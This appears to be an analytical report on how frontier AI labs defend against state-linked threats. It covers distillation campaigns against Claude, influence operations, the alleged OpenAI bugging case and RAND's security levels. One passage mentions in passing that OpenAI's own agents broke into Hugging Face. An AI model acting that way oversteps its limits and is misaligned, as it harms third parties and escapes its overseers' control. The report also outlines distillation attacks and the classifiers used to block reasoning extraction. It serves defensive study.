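Bans alone had little effect. Anthropic said in February that the copiers bought access from resellers who ran large networks of fraudulent accounts, including one network with more than 20,000 accounts at once. New accounts replaced the ones Anthropic closed. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

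Public accusation doesn't seem to have stopped them either. Anthropic counted more than 23 million exchanges by Moonshot between May and July, up from the 3.4 million it had reported in February, though better detection may explain some of the increase. In the same September report, Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven China-based labs. According to ThePrint, Anthropic linked the largest campaign to Alibaba.

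In October, Anthropic reported better results from making the material harder to copy. The copiers most wanted Claude's reasoning, which the model writes out before it answers. The company restricted how that reasoning could move between accounts, trained classifiers to block attempts to extract it, and began charging for some blocked requests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggested that the amount of data copiers harvested fell by around 90 to 99 percent.

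Anthropic made those measurements itself, on its own service. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* pointed out that they don't prove the attackers gave up or aren't using other providers. Tom's Hardware added that foreign developers also buy logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, and banning the developers' own accounts can't prevent this. The defences also cost money, and Anthropic acknowledged turning away significant revenue, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

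Still, a tenfold reduction would be a large effect, and Anthropic didn't need to prove a link to any state to achieve it. But the accusations also grew from a dispute over terms of service into one between the US and Chinese governments, partly because the labs had asked for help. In its February post, Anthropic had argued that the copying strengthened the case for American controls on chip exports. In April a White House memo described industrial-scale distillation by foreign actors and singled out China. In September US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies by name, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). China rejected the claims and promised "countermeasures" if Washington used them as a pretext to contain its AI industry.

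### Foreign operators and genuine opponents

Opponents of data centres complain about electricity bills, water and noise, and foreign operators run some of the accounts that repeat these complaints online. In June 2026 OpenAI said it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the first group, which wrote comments and drew comic strips blaming data centres for rising electricity prices. X accounts that were probably fake then posted the comments and comics.

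OpenAI identified the operators by how they used ChatGPT, not by their opinions. The operators wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese asking for English comments in the voices of invented Americans. They used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach a service that OpenAI doesn't offer in China. They asked for code to automate logins across several social networks. They also asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which described how to build believable accounts and avoid detection. Many people in America write in Chinese or use a VPN, so either sign alone would have been poor evidence. The work reports were the most revealing sign because few genuine residents would have written them.

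OpenAI judged that the first group's operators were likely employees of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. It said it could not establish which institution the operators of the second group, which criticized American tariffs and technology policy, belonged to.

OpenAI had weaker evidence about a related network of X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had exposed their data. None of them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company relied on their public behaviour, such as how often they reposted the other accounts, and said only that a link was likely. This caution was particularly welcome because the accounts were attacking OpenAI itself.

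The company also acknowledged that the debate about data centres was legitimate. It found no evidence that the campaigns had spread beyond their own accounts, and most of the posts got little or no response. The campaigns are therefore some evidence of what Chinese contractors were trying to do, but they do little to explain why Americans object to data centres.

Industry groups were less careful about attribution. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* reported that they blamed China and its proxies for a wave of hostile posts, while admitting that they couldn't say precisely how many came from China. Their examples included accounts in Poland, Bangladesh and Africa, and the African account's post was based on a New York Times article. A Bangladeshi page called "Indiana Life" may be working for Beijing, but it could just as well be seeking advertising money.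 A Gallup survey in May found that 71 percent of Americans opposed building data centres in their own communities.

A company that mistakes its neighbours for foreign agents insults people who are objecting to their own electricity bills, and leaves their complaint unanswered. It may also expose them to more serious harm, since the chairman of a House committee had already accused American nonprofits of taking Chinese money to stir up opposition. When the company later has good evidence of a foreign operation, fewer people will believe it.

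Careful findings can also lose their qualifications as other people repeat them. OpenAI had described a likely contractor for provincial governments. Within days, FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, described operators "working on behalf of Beijing" and called for sanctions and possibly tighter export controls. A lab can't control how others quote it, but it can state the limits of its attribution in the first paragraph, where a hurried reader will see them.

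FDD more usefully suggested that the government give victim companies intelligence to support civil suits against the Chinese contractors, which would let a court test the claim.

### The attacks on suppliers in spring 2026

Labs can close accounts on their own services, but they also depend on other firms' software and data. In spring 2026 hackers attacked the software that AI companies build with, stole private information and planted backdoors on developers' computers. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #71* reported that Google's threat intelligence group had attributed one of the largest attacks to hackers linked to North Korea.

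The newsletter does not attribute the theft from Mercor to anyone. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data, supplied both OpenAI and Anthropic. Hackers stole its private data and put it up for auction. A person familiar with the situation said Mercor had paid a ransom, but it remained unclear whether the hackers would release or sell the data anyway.

An auction and a ransom suggest criminals, but they don't rule out a state, since the North Korean team accused of the Sony attack allegedly went on to rob a central bank. The timing doesn't show that North Korea robbed Mercor, because several groups can be active in the same spring. Who was responsible matters a good deal in deciding whether to pay a ransom, because paying North Korean hackers could violate US sanctions.

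The thief's identity mattered less to Mercor's customers. The stolen files included material that could help someone impersonate Mercor's experts, and a lab should check those experts' identities and change any shared passwords no matter who has the files. To do that, the lab needs a prompt warning. The newsletter doesn't report how warnings reached OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is hard to tell whether they heard first from Mercor, investigators or news of the auction. Relying on public announcements would be a poor system because the thieves can read them too.

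### What a consortium could add

The simplest things for labs to share are the server addresses, payment details and patterns of prompts that identify an attacker. Anthropic said in February that it was passing these to other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. Sharing helps because an attacker banned by one lab can open an account at another, so Anthropic's defences may protect its own models without reducing copying across the industry.

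Labs could also investigate together. Anthropic based some of its February attributions partly on reports from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Two labs that reach the same conclusion from different logs have a stronger case than either alone, but if both rely on the same list of suspicious addresses, the second lab's agreement adds no evidence. A joint statement should therefore explain what each lab saw for itself, and labs that saw nothing shouldn't sign it.

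Common thresholds for warning victims and naming attackers would be just as useful, and easier to agree on before an incident than during one. Members might promise to warn a likely victim within a day, even if they cannot identify the attacker. They might agree to name a company only with evidence that ties its staff to the accounts, and to name a state only when a government or a second investigator has independently reached the same conclusion. Having rules matters more than their exact terms, because a lab that is angry about a theft, or wants a law passed, will be tempted to lower its standards.

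Governments could provide part of the structure for sharing warnings. Several American industries already have an information sharing and analysis centre, through which competitors exchange warnings, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed one for AI. ARI, which published *The Invisible Backbone*, wants the president to go further and designate AI as critical infrastructure, which would bring AI companies under a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents and give the sector a lead agency. ARI also wants the intelligence agencies to assess threats to AI and share what they legally can with the companies.

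The last of these would probably help most, since labs can't gather that kind of intelligence themselves. Designation isn't certain, though. In 2024 the White House declined to designate the space and biotechnology industries, partly because officials thought existing sectors already covered their risks. ARI argues that AI is different because it has unusual vulnerabilities and no comparable regulator.

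### The limits of acting together

The members of an AI consortium would be one another's main competitors, and antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Sharing the address of a malicious server is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement that every member will refuse to serve a particular Chinese developer looks more like a boycott, especially if that developer sells a cheaper product. Sharing the evidence and letting each member decide alone whom to ban is safer. While it was in force, the 2015 US law on sharing cyber warnings also gave companies some protection from antitrust claims.

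Liability is a particular problem for AI labs because their evidence is largely what users typed, and some of it belongs to people who have done nothing wrong. The traffic that DeepSeek allegedly forwarded to Claude included working login details for a Russian government database. A lab that used such details, or passed them to an American intelligence agency, would be doing more than defending its service, and Moscow could reasonably regard the lab as part of an intelligence operation. A consortium needs a rule that members remove such material before they share anything. A member that wrongly accuses a company of theft may also have to defend the claim in court.

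Rivalry will also limit what members disclose. Reporting a break-in can frighten a lab's customers and investors, while a competitor can use the warning without taking that risk. Labs may also hesitate to describe their defences to firms that hire from the same small pool of engineers. This is a reason to start with a narrow exchange of indicators, which benefits every member quickly.

The hardest limit is political. If American companies jointly accuse Chinese ones while also lobbying for export controls, Beijing can easily argue that the accusations are part of an effort to hold China back. That argument may persuade people in other countries even if the evidence is sound. A consortium could weaken it by separating its technical findings from its policy requests, admitting members from outside the United States, and applying the same rules to American companies that copy Chinese models.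 Labs could also publish their own attributions and use the consortium mainly for private warnings, which victims need quickly and no government has to answer in public.

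## The listening device at OpenAI, October 2026

A lab can close an outsider's account, but an employee already has access to its offices, computers and staff. In autumn 2026, OpenAI found a hidden recorder in one of its meeting rooms, and the FBI arrested one of its engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen. Prosecutors say he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, but they have not charged him with working for Saudi Arabia. He has pleaded not guilty to the one offence he is charged with.

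### The recorder behind the television

On or about 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint. According to OpenAI, somebody had concealed the device in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier, and the device's contents were encrypted. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments. Alfozan was not authorised to attend them, but cameras had recorded him near the room on several dates.

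Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, reported further allegations from the complaint. Alfozan allegedly asked a productivity tool about OpenAI's meeting rooms, calendars and executive locations. Somebody also used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask about building a continuous recorder and encrypting a memory card. One query included the device's MAC address, an identifier meant to be unique to one piece of hardware. If that is right, it is the strongest of these clues because it would link the account to this particular device, whereas many engineers build gadgets and walk past conference rooms.

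According to the complaint, Alfozan entered the room on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff allegedly found his unattended bag elsewhere in the office, containing his wallet, his ID and a second, similar recorder. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and the Justice Department announced the case on 13 October.

### What the charge covers

Prosecutors charged Alfozan under a federal recording statute with using or trying to use a device to intercept other people's conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. They did not charge him as a foreign agent or with stealing trade secrets, and Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) confirms that the 27 October indictment was also for interception alone. His lawyer stressed the same point and called the allegations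 "wholly out of character", according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint.

The evidence of Saudi connections comes mostly from later court filings. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, Alfozan allegedly used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and learn which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, adds that he looked for details of a visit to OpenAI by Saudi communications ministry officials on 9 September. He was also in touch with the minister, who attended a round table that Alfozan hosted in San Francisco that month.

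The royal, whom prosecutors did not name, repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. Alfozan replied in May that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested, according to Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch* (2026). The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reported that he had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His wife and baby left the country the day after his arrest, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official paid for.

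All this is suspicious, but it also fits an engineer who was planning a well-paid career at home and wanted to know what OpenAI had offered the Saudis before he got there. A job offer from a royal doesn't show that the royal told him to plant a recorder. Hosting a round table with a minister is ordinary networking in an industry where Saudi Arabia is a large investor.

### From "not aware of any" to 540 recordings

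Prosecutors first told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. In a filing on 23 November, however, they said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reported that he had allegedly sorted the files by date, renamed them by content and uploaded some to Dropbox. Prosecutors thought many of the recordings might contain trade secrets. His phone held a photograph of what looked like confidential terms for a partnership between OpenAI and another company.

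At a hearing the next day, a prosecutor said that one device held 540 recordings and that investigators had certainly found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse still released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that prosecutors had asked for Alfozan to be returned to custody, with a hearing set for 3 December. The court scheduled the trial for 20 January 2027, though the defence planned to seek a delay.

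Alfozan's lawyers have described him as an over-curious tinkerer with no special or covert ties to the Saudi government. If the recordings are what prosecutors say they are, it is hard to believe he was only tinkering, because someone testing a gadget has no need to transcribe and file dozens of meetings. But the recordings are weak evidence of such ties, since nobody has publicly shown that any of them reached anyone in Saudi Arabia.

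### How OpenAI handled it

OpenAI found the recorder during a routine check, according to Antena 3. This is a good reason to search meeting rooms regularly, because network monitoring cannot replace physical searches. The company then examined the device and reviewed camera footage, and it says it used its AI to work out who had planted the recorder.

OpenAI seems to have done this quietly. If Alfozan planted the recorder, his visit to the room five days after its discovery suggests that he didn't know anyone had found it. OpenAI has not said whether it was waiting for him to come back, but the visit gave investigators more evidence. The company also referred the matter to the FBI and fired him on the day of his arrest, three days before his flight.

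Google had handled a suspected insider differently in December 2023. An internal investigator confronted an engineer, Linwei Ding, after noticing that he was uploading files, and Ding said he had no intention of leaving. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reported that he soon booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. The FBI arrested him in California the following March, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Still, a company with good evidence against an employee should probably call the police before it talks to the employee, while quietly limiting that person's access.

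OpenAI disclosed the incident in the week prosecutors unsealed the complaint, without naming Alfozan. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026), the company said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors' later claims don't contradict this, but the statement didn't cover spoken plans or partnership terms, which a recorder in that room was most likely to pick up. The recordings also allegedly go back to well before 28 September, when OpenAI thought the device had been installed, so a company that finds a bug should assume that information may have leaked before that bug was installed.

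Government officials made broader claims than the company did. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited the arrest as a reason for winning the "global super intelligence race", although the charge did not require foreign involvement.

### The warnings before the device

Several former employees told Reuters that the discovery did not surprise them. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had been raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came to think management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

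Their main complaint was that too many people could see the details of projects unrelated to their own work, because OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, which employees often modified. In 2023, after an outsider broke in and took details about GPT-4, researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner shared a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" with some board members.

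OpenAI said that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. It said that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict controls, that the shared repository does not contain model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. It also said the hacker in the 2023 break-in had reached only chat channels open to the whole company. OpenAI disputed how much the open access exposed, but largely did not contest the former employees' basic description of that access.

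OpenAI has since restricted access to sensitive work, but not only because of the recorder. In August, before anyone found the recorder behind the television, the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure after its own agents broke into Hugging Face. It announced a further "internal security sprint" after Reuters asked it for comment.

The internal AI tool could have prevented some of the alleged preparation by refusing to tell an engineer where executives met and when they were travelling. Tighter access to code would not have done this, nor would it have prevented the use of a microphone. Access by need, the rule that employees can open only what their work requires, has to cover calendars and travel plans as well as code. It also has to cover AI assistants, which can find in seconds documents that an employee is allowed to read but would never have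 come across.

### Preparing staff for approaches

OpenAI was already training employees to expect spies. In one scenario, Mint reported, a stranger regularly brings a child to a San Francisco playground, befriends an employee who is there with their own child, and begins to ask about work. Other sessions cover offers of money, eavesdropping in cafes and seduction. The company tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use laptop privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings.

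This training is cheap and sensible, but it mainly covers approaches from strangers. The approach that prosecutors describe was a job offer from somebody Alfozan messaged throughout 2025 and 2026. Staff need to know that a flattering invitation from a ministry in their home country also counts as an approach, even if it turns out to be harmless.

Employees also need to be able to report an approach without risking their jobs. The company most needs to hear from an employee who has already said too much to a new friend, but that employee also has the most to lose by speaking up. A workable rule would protect anyone who promptly reports an approach, even an embarrassing one, and punish only deliberate concealment. Security staff should receive the report, because an employee may not want a manager to know about an affair or a debt.

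The company should treat travel the same way. An engineer visiting family in a country whose government wants the company's secrets should be able to borrow a clean laptop and leave work accounts behind, and should have a number to call if officials ask questions. If a government threatens an employee's relatives, the employee needs a lawyer, a contact at the FBI and perhaps help moving the family. The company could also temporarily remove the employee's access to whatever the government wants, while keeping them on full pay, so that they can truthfully say they can't get it.

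### Screening by nationality

Some Trump administration officials want AI labs to focus more on employees' nationality and less on their conduct. They have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a national security vulnerability and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing.

The argument has some force. Governments can pressure their own citizens through relatives and passports in ways they can't easily use on other people. A ban on hiring Chinese nationals would have kept Ding out of Google, and a ban on hiring Saudis would have kept Alfozan out of OpenAI, where he was the only Saudi employee.

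But a lab would first have to decide which countries to ban. A list of America's main adversaries would have missed Alfozan, because Saudi Arabia is a partner whose state-backed AI firm has invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's xAI. Alfozan also had a green card and a US citizenship interview scheduled for 6 November, so a rule based on citizenship might soon have stopped applying to him. A rule based on birthplace would permanently exclude even people who left a country because they feared its government.

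Spies can also recruit American citizens. In 2022, a jury convicted one, Ahmad Abouammo, of spying for Saudi Arabia while he worked at Twitter. He had passed on private information about the kingdom's critics in return for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

A ban would do serious harm. Many of the world's top AI researchers come from China, and the leading American labs all employ large numbers of foreign nationals. Nearly everyone a ban excluded would be innocent, and some would take their skills to competitors abroad. US law also generally forbids employers from discriminating by national origin, with exceptions for some national security work. Even a milder policy of extra suspicion could backfire, because a Chinese researcher who expects to lose her job for reporting an approach from a Chinese official will keep quiet about it.

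Rules about conduct and access apply to everyone and exclude far fewer people. A lab can require all staff to disclose outside job talks with governments, and can investigate anyone who carries a recorder into a restricted room or uploads confidential files in bulk. But these rules may catch violations late. Ding allegedly uploaded more than 500 files over about a year before Google confronted him. Monitoring is also unpleasant for staff, and it can still single people out by nationality. The only Saudi at a company may have innocent reasons to look up its meetings with Saudi officials, so such searches should raise questions only if the same searches by an American would.

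### A case that doesn't need a state

To convict Alfozan, prosecutors have to prove that he deliberately recorded other people's conversations or tried to, but not why. In their October filing they argued that his conduct was criminal whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both. A charge of economic espionage would require evidence that he meant to benefit a foreign government or knew that he would, and prosecutors had not made any such evidence public by early December.

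Leaving the question of Saudi involvement open made a proportionate response much easier. OpenAI could fire an employee and the FBI could arrest him within ten days of the discovery. If prosecutors later find evidence of Saudi involvement, they can add charges, and the US government can raise the matter with the Saudi government. If they don't, neither the company nor the courts will have accused a friendly government of something it didn't do. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* reports that the Saudi consulate offered to pay his bail and to refuse him travel documents. The consulate might have cooperated less if the court had also been trying Saudi Arabia.

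The drawback is that if a state did send him, it has lost only one source. Prosecuting the individual also works only if he can be arrested. Ali Alzabarah, another Twitter employee accused of helping Saudi officials, left the United States before prosecutors could charge him, and the United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia.

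## The RAND security levels and where the leading labs stand

Protecting its systems is a company's obvious first response to state-linked attackers. It can do this without accusing anyone and before anyone attempts a theft, whereas prosecutors can act only after an attempt. Deciding how much protection is enough is difficult, and most public discussion of that question uses a scale from RAND, an American research organisation.

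### How the scale works

RAND (2024) set out the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, after interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The report lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, in nine categories that range from ordinary computer break-ins to bribery, supply-chain tampering and armed raids. The vast majority of the 38 have already been used somewhere. A lab has to consider all nine categories, because even excellent software doesn't prevent an employee from being bribed.

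The researchers also sorted attacks into five classes by the skill, money and staff behind them. The classes describe operations, so one intelligence service can appear in two of them. Its routine operations, which may number more than a hundred a year, belong in the fourth class, and its few top-priority operations belong in the fifth. A lab's defences might therefore hold against a government for years and fail once that government makes the lab's model a top priority.

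Each security level corresponds to the class of attack that a system should be able to stop, and includes everything required at the levels below it. These are some of the main additions at each level:

| Level | Should stop | Access and isolation | Hardware and supply chain | Staff and premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs, multifactor login | Modern devices, a check on the reputation of software | Basic security training |
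| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, a record of every copy | Reviews of suppliers' security | Guarded data centres, logs of visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access, software that makes copying hard | Suppliers as secure as the lab itself | A programme to detect insider threats, regular sweeps for hidden devices |
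| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Audited hardware, chips that protect the weights even during use | Integrity tests for staff, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network for weights outside production use | Hardware and software made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers | Supervision of everyone who enters, protection for executives and key staff |

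The number of independent layers of defence also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL3 is demanding, but a company can reach it and still work much like other technology companies. At SL4 the lab stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, and it may have to change how it builds data centres. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, that the missing technology might take around five years to develop, and that a lab would probably need help from national security agencies.

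The experts largely agreed about the bottom two levels but disagreed widely about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others thought unnecessary or impractical. The upper half of the scale is therefore an informed guess, and RAND offered the whole scale as guidance, without any procedure for certifying a lab.

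### The rating of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. A Reuters summary in Daily Sabah attributed the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify it, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, has studied the companies' security practices and said on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta. She considered this well below what a lab needs to defend against a country like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser whom RAND thanked for contributing ideas to its 2024 study, said, also on the record, that the labs "could do a lot more and should frankly be required to".

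Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem required continued cooperation between companies and governments, but it did not deny the claim. Gupta's account includes no reply from OpenAI.

The rating is probably about right for Anthropic, because the company had already conceded much of it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a post on a security blog, summarises the report Anthropic published on 14 August. Anthropic said its protections were meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state hackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. It added that no leading developer, itself included, met that higher standard. This is credible for Anthropic, which had no reason to understate its own security, but less so for competitors, whose systems it can't inspect.

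Anthropic's own standard, ASL-3, is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insider threats, which SL3 covers, so a lab could meet ASL-3 and fall a little short of SL3. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, which is compatible with the newspaper's report.

### What the labs have put in place

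Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls. Two people must approve access to the weights, for example, and company machines run only approved programs. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. RAND's experts had argued heatedly about such limits, which some thought extremely useful and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Anthropic can evidently work with them, but outsiders can't tell how well the limits would stop a capable thief. The August report listed ten controls and redacted caveats on six of them, without identifying the six.

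OpenAI began tightening its security in the summer of 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. The Ukrainian news site Babel, relaying a Financial Times report, described fingerprint scanners on some rooms, offline computers, and a rule that nothing may connect to the internet without specific approval. Staff on one secret project had to check that a colleague also belonged to it before discussing it in shared offices. Former employees' complaint about open access may still apply to OpenAI's less secret work.

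Suppliers are another weak point. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned from an outside tip in April 2026 that contractors at its data-labelling vendors were using models outside their assigned work. One of these was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models, which the contractors had been able to access for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any model weights. The quick response is reassuring, but Anthropic relied on an outsider to detect the misuse.

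The August report also gave reasons to expect the job to get harder. Labs keep adding computing sites run by different providers, some with weaker security than others, and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defenders can adapt. Theft also becomes more attractive as labs close off other ways to copy a model's abilities. Anthropic's success against distillation may therefore have given a determined rival a stronger reason to try to steal the weights.

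A thief would also gain more than before. In the week of the Financial Times report, the US National Security Agency said that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though the agency and other officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread.

A lab whose weights are secure can still lose the techniques that make its models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scale to these techniques. Between 2012 and 2023, they halved the computing power that a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months. They are harder to guard than weights, which can stay on a few secured machines, because researchers remember them and can pass them on in conversation. The recorder in OpenAI's conference room could have captured many such ideas, though not the weights.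 The study's main remedy is to divide up information, staff and systems so that few people know the whole of anything important.

### Keeping the secrets and losing the site

RAND's 2024 scale covers only theft and copying. It leaves out a model's integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and its availability (it keeps running). Without stealing anything, an attacker can cut a site's power or cooling, or corrupt a lab's training data, which may produce a bad model. Encryption would not have prevented the damage from the Iranian drones that hit three Amazon data centres in March 2026. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, the strikes interrupted the sites' power and set off fire-suppression systems that caused water damage.

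American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls the missing goal "continuity of compute", or keeping data centres running through attacks and accidents. Many measures that make theft harder also make sabotage harder, such as guards, checks on suppliers and regular comparisons of a system with a known clean copy.

But protecting the weights from theft can also conflict with protecting them from sabotage. Keeping fewer copies gives a thief fewer chances but makes it easier for one fire to destroy them all. SL5 forbids any backup method for recovering a lost encryption key, so a saboteur who destroyed the key might do as much harm as one who destroyed the weights. At that level, RAND also puts security well above availability, and forbids engineers to connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault. A lab that fears sabotage needs at least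 one well-guarded copy at a second site and a repair plan that works under its own security rules.

### The Gladstone report's claims about sabotage

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes the most alarming public claims about sabotage. Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI and security. They interviewed more than 100 specialists and visited data centres with former special forces operators. They assert that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab, and that Chinese-made parts could contain hidden means of spying on or sabotaging the data centres.

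TIME reported their most striking estimate, that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. They redacted the details, which was responsible but means readers can't check whether the attack would work or whether the estimate assumes an unusually careless operator. They also said they had learned of a real attack on one component that would have shut a large site for months if it had succeeded, but they named neither the site nor the company.

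Their argument about spare parts is easier to assess. China makes most or all of the world's supply of many important components, and buyers already wait several years for some of them. A cheap attack on the right part could cause a very long shutdown. They expect China to delay replacements, especially if it thinks the United States is close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They say waiting times will "lengthen mysteriously", a sign that China is diverting parts to its own sites.

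The dependence is a serious weakness, but longer waits for transformers would be poor evidence of Chinese interference, because a worldwide rush to build data centres would also cause them. A company doesn't have to know the cause, since buying spare transformers in advance helps in either case.

OpenAI told TIME that the report's claims about its own security appeared outdated. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, took the general warning more seriously. He pointed out that criminal gangs had already accessed the chipmaker Nvidia's intellectual property, and that Chinese intelligence was far more capable than those gangs. His point supports the report's warning about theft, but it isn't evidence of whether $20,000 could close a data centre.

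### What IAPS recommends

IAPS reaches less dramatic conclusions from interviews with and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It makes four recommendations to Western governments:

- Write a security standard for AI data centres, starting with current best practice and later rising to what would stop an advanced state.
- Pay for research on neglected defences, including chips that don't leak secrets through their electrical emissions.
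- Have AI companies and governments exchange information about incidents and near misses.
- Find out which important components come from China, and move their production to more trusted places.

A published security standard would probably help soonest. The public now learns a lab's security level from two unnamed newspaper sources. If independent inspectors checked sites against the standard, insurers and customers could reward companies that spent more on security, and governments could refuse to buy from those that didn't. The standard would also apply to the firms that own and run the buildings, which labs often don't control. Moving the supply chains also matters, but Harris and Harris expect it to take years.

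Builders have good reason to start on security now. IAPS notes that security is cheaper to add at the design stage than afterwards, and that some features can't be added later at all. Edouard Harris told TIME that the country could end up with dozens of sites that nobody could bring up to the necessary level.

### What security costs

The biggest drawback may be slower research. Rosen said stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and giving fewer employees access, all of which could delay better models. A researcher who now tests an idea on the company's best model in an afternoon might have to request approval, go to a special room and work without the internet. Protecting ideas is even more disruptive because at the higher levels it can involve government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and conversations.

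Securing a finished model while it runs is easier than securing the development of a new one. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes sites that engineers could build with proven technology, if users accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends them for national security and emergency work. They would not suit a team that changes its model every day.

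Competition makes it hard for one lab to accept the delay alone. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that, in his view, the company's leaders knew they would lose power and glory by falling behind but wouldn't lose their jobs over bad security, though he admitted he was guessing. The incentive he described applies to every lab, and it supports Neuberger's case for a legal requirement, since a rule that slows all American labs equally wouldn't put any of them behind the others. They might still lose ground to foreign labs. Harris and Harris answer that a lead is worth little if the rival can copy it, which is a fair point about weights and ideas that a rival can steal.

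Reaching the highest levels also makes a company dependent on its government. Rosen thinks the labs need specialised security expertise from Washington. Officials who provide that help may want a say in whom the lab hires and what it builds. Foreign governments may find it harder to believe the lab is a private business.

### Whether protection could alarm a rival

Steps that one country takes for its own safety can look to another like preparation for an attack, which political scientists call the security dilemma. If a leading American lab moved its best model to an isolated, guarded site and let the government vet its staff, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect a weapons project. They would also learn less from spying, and a government that can't see a rival's progress may assume the worst. Harris and Harris give Chinese officials some grounds for suspicion, because the two want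 any national superintelligence project to be part of an effort to disrupt similar projects abroad.

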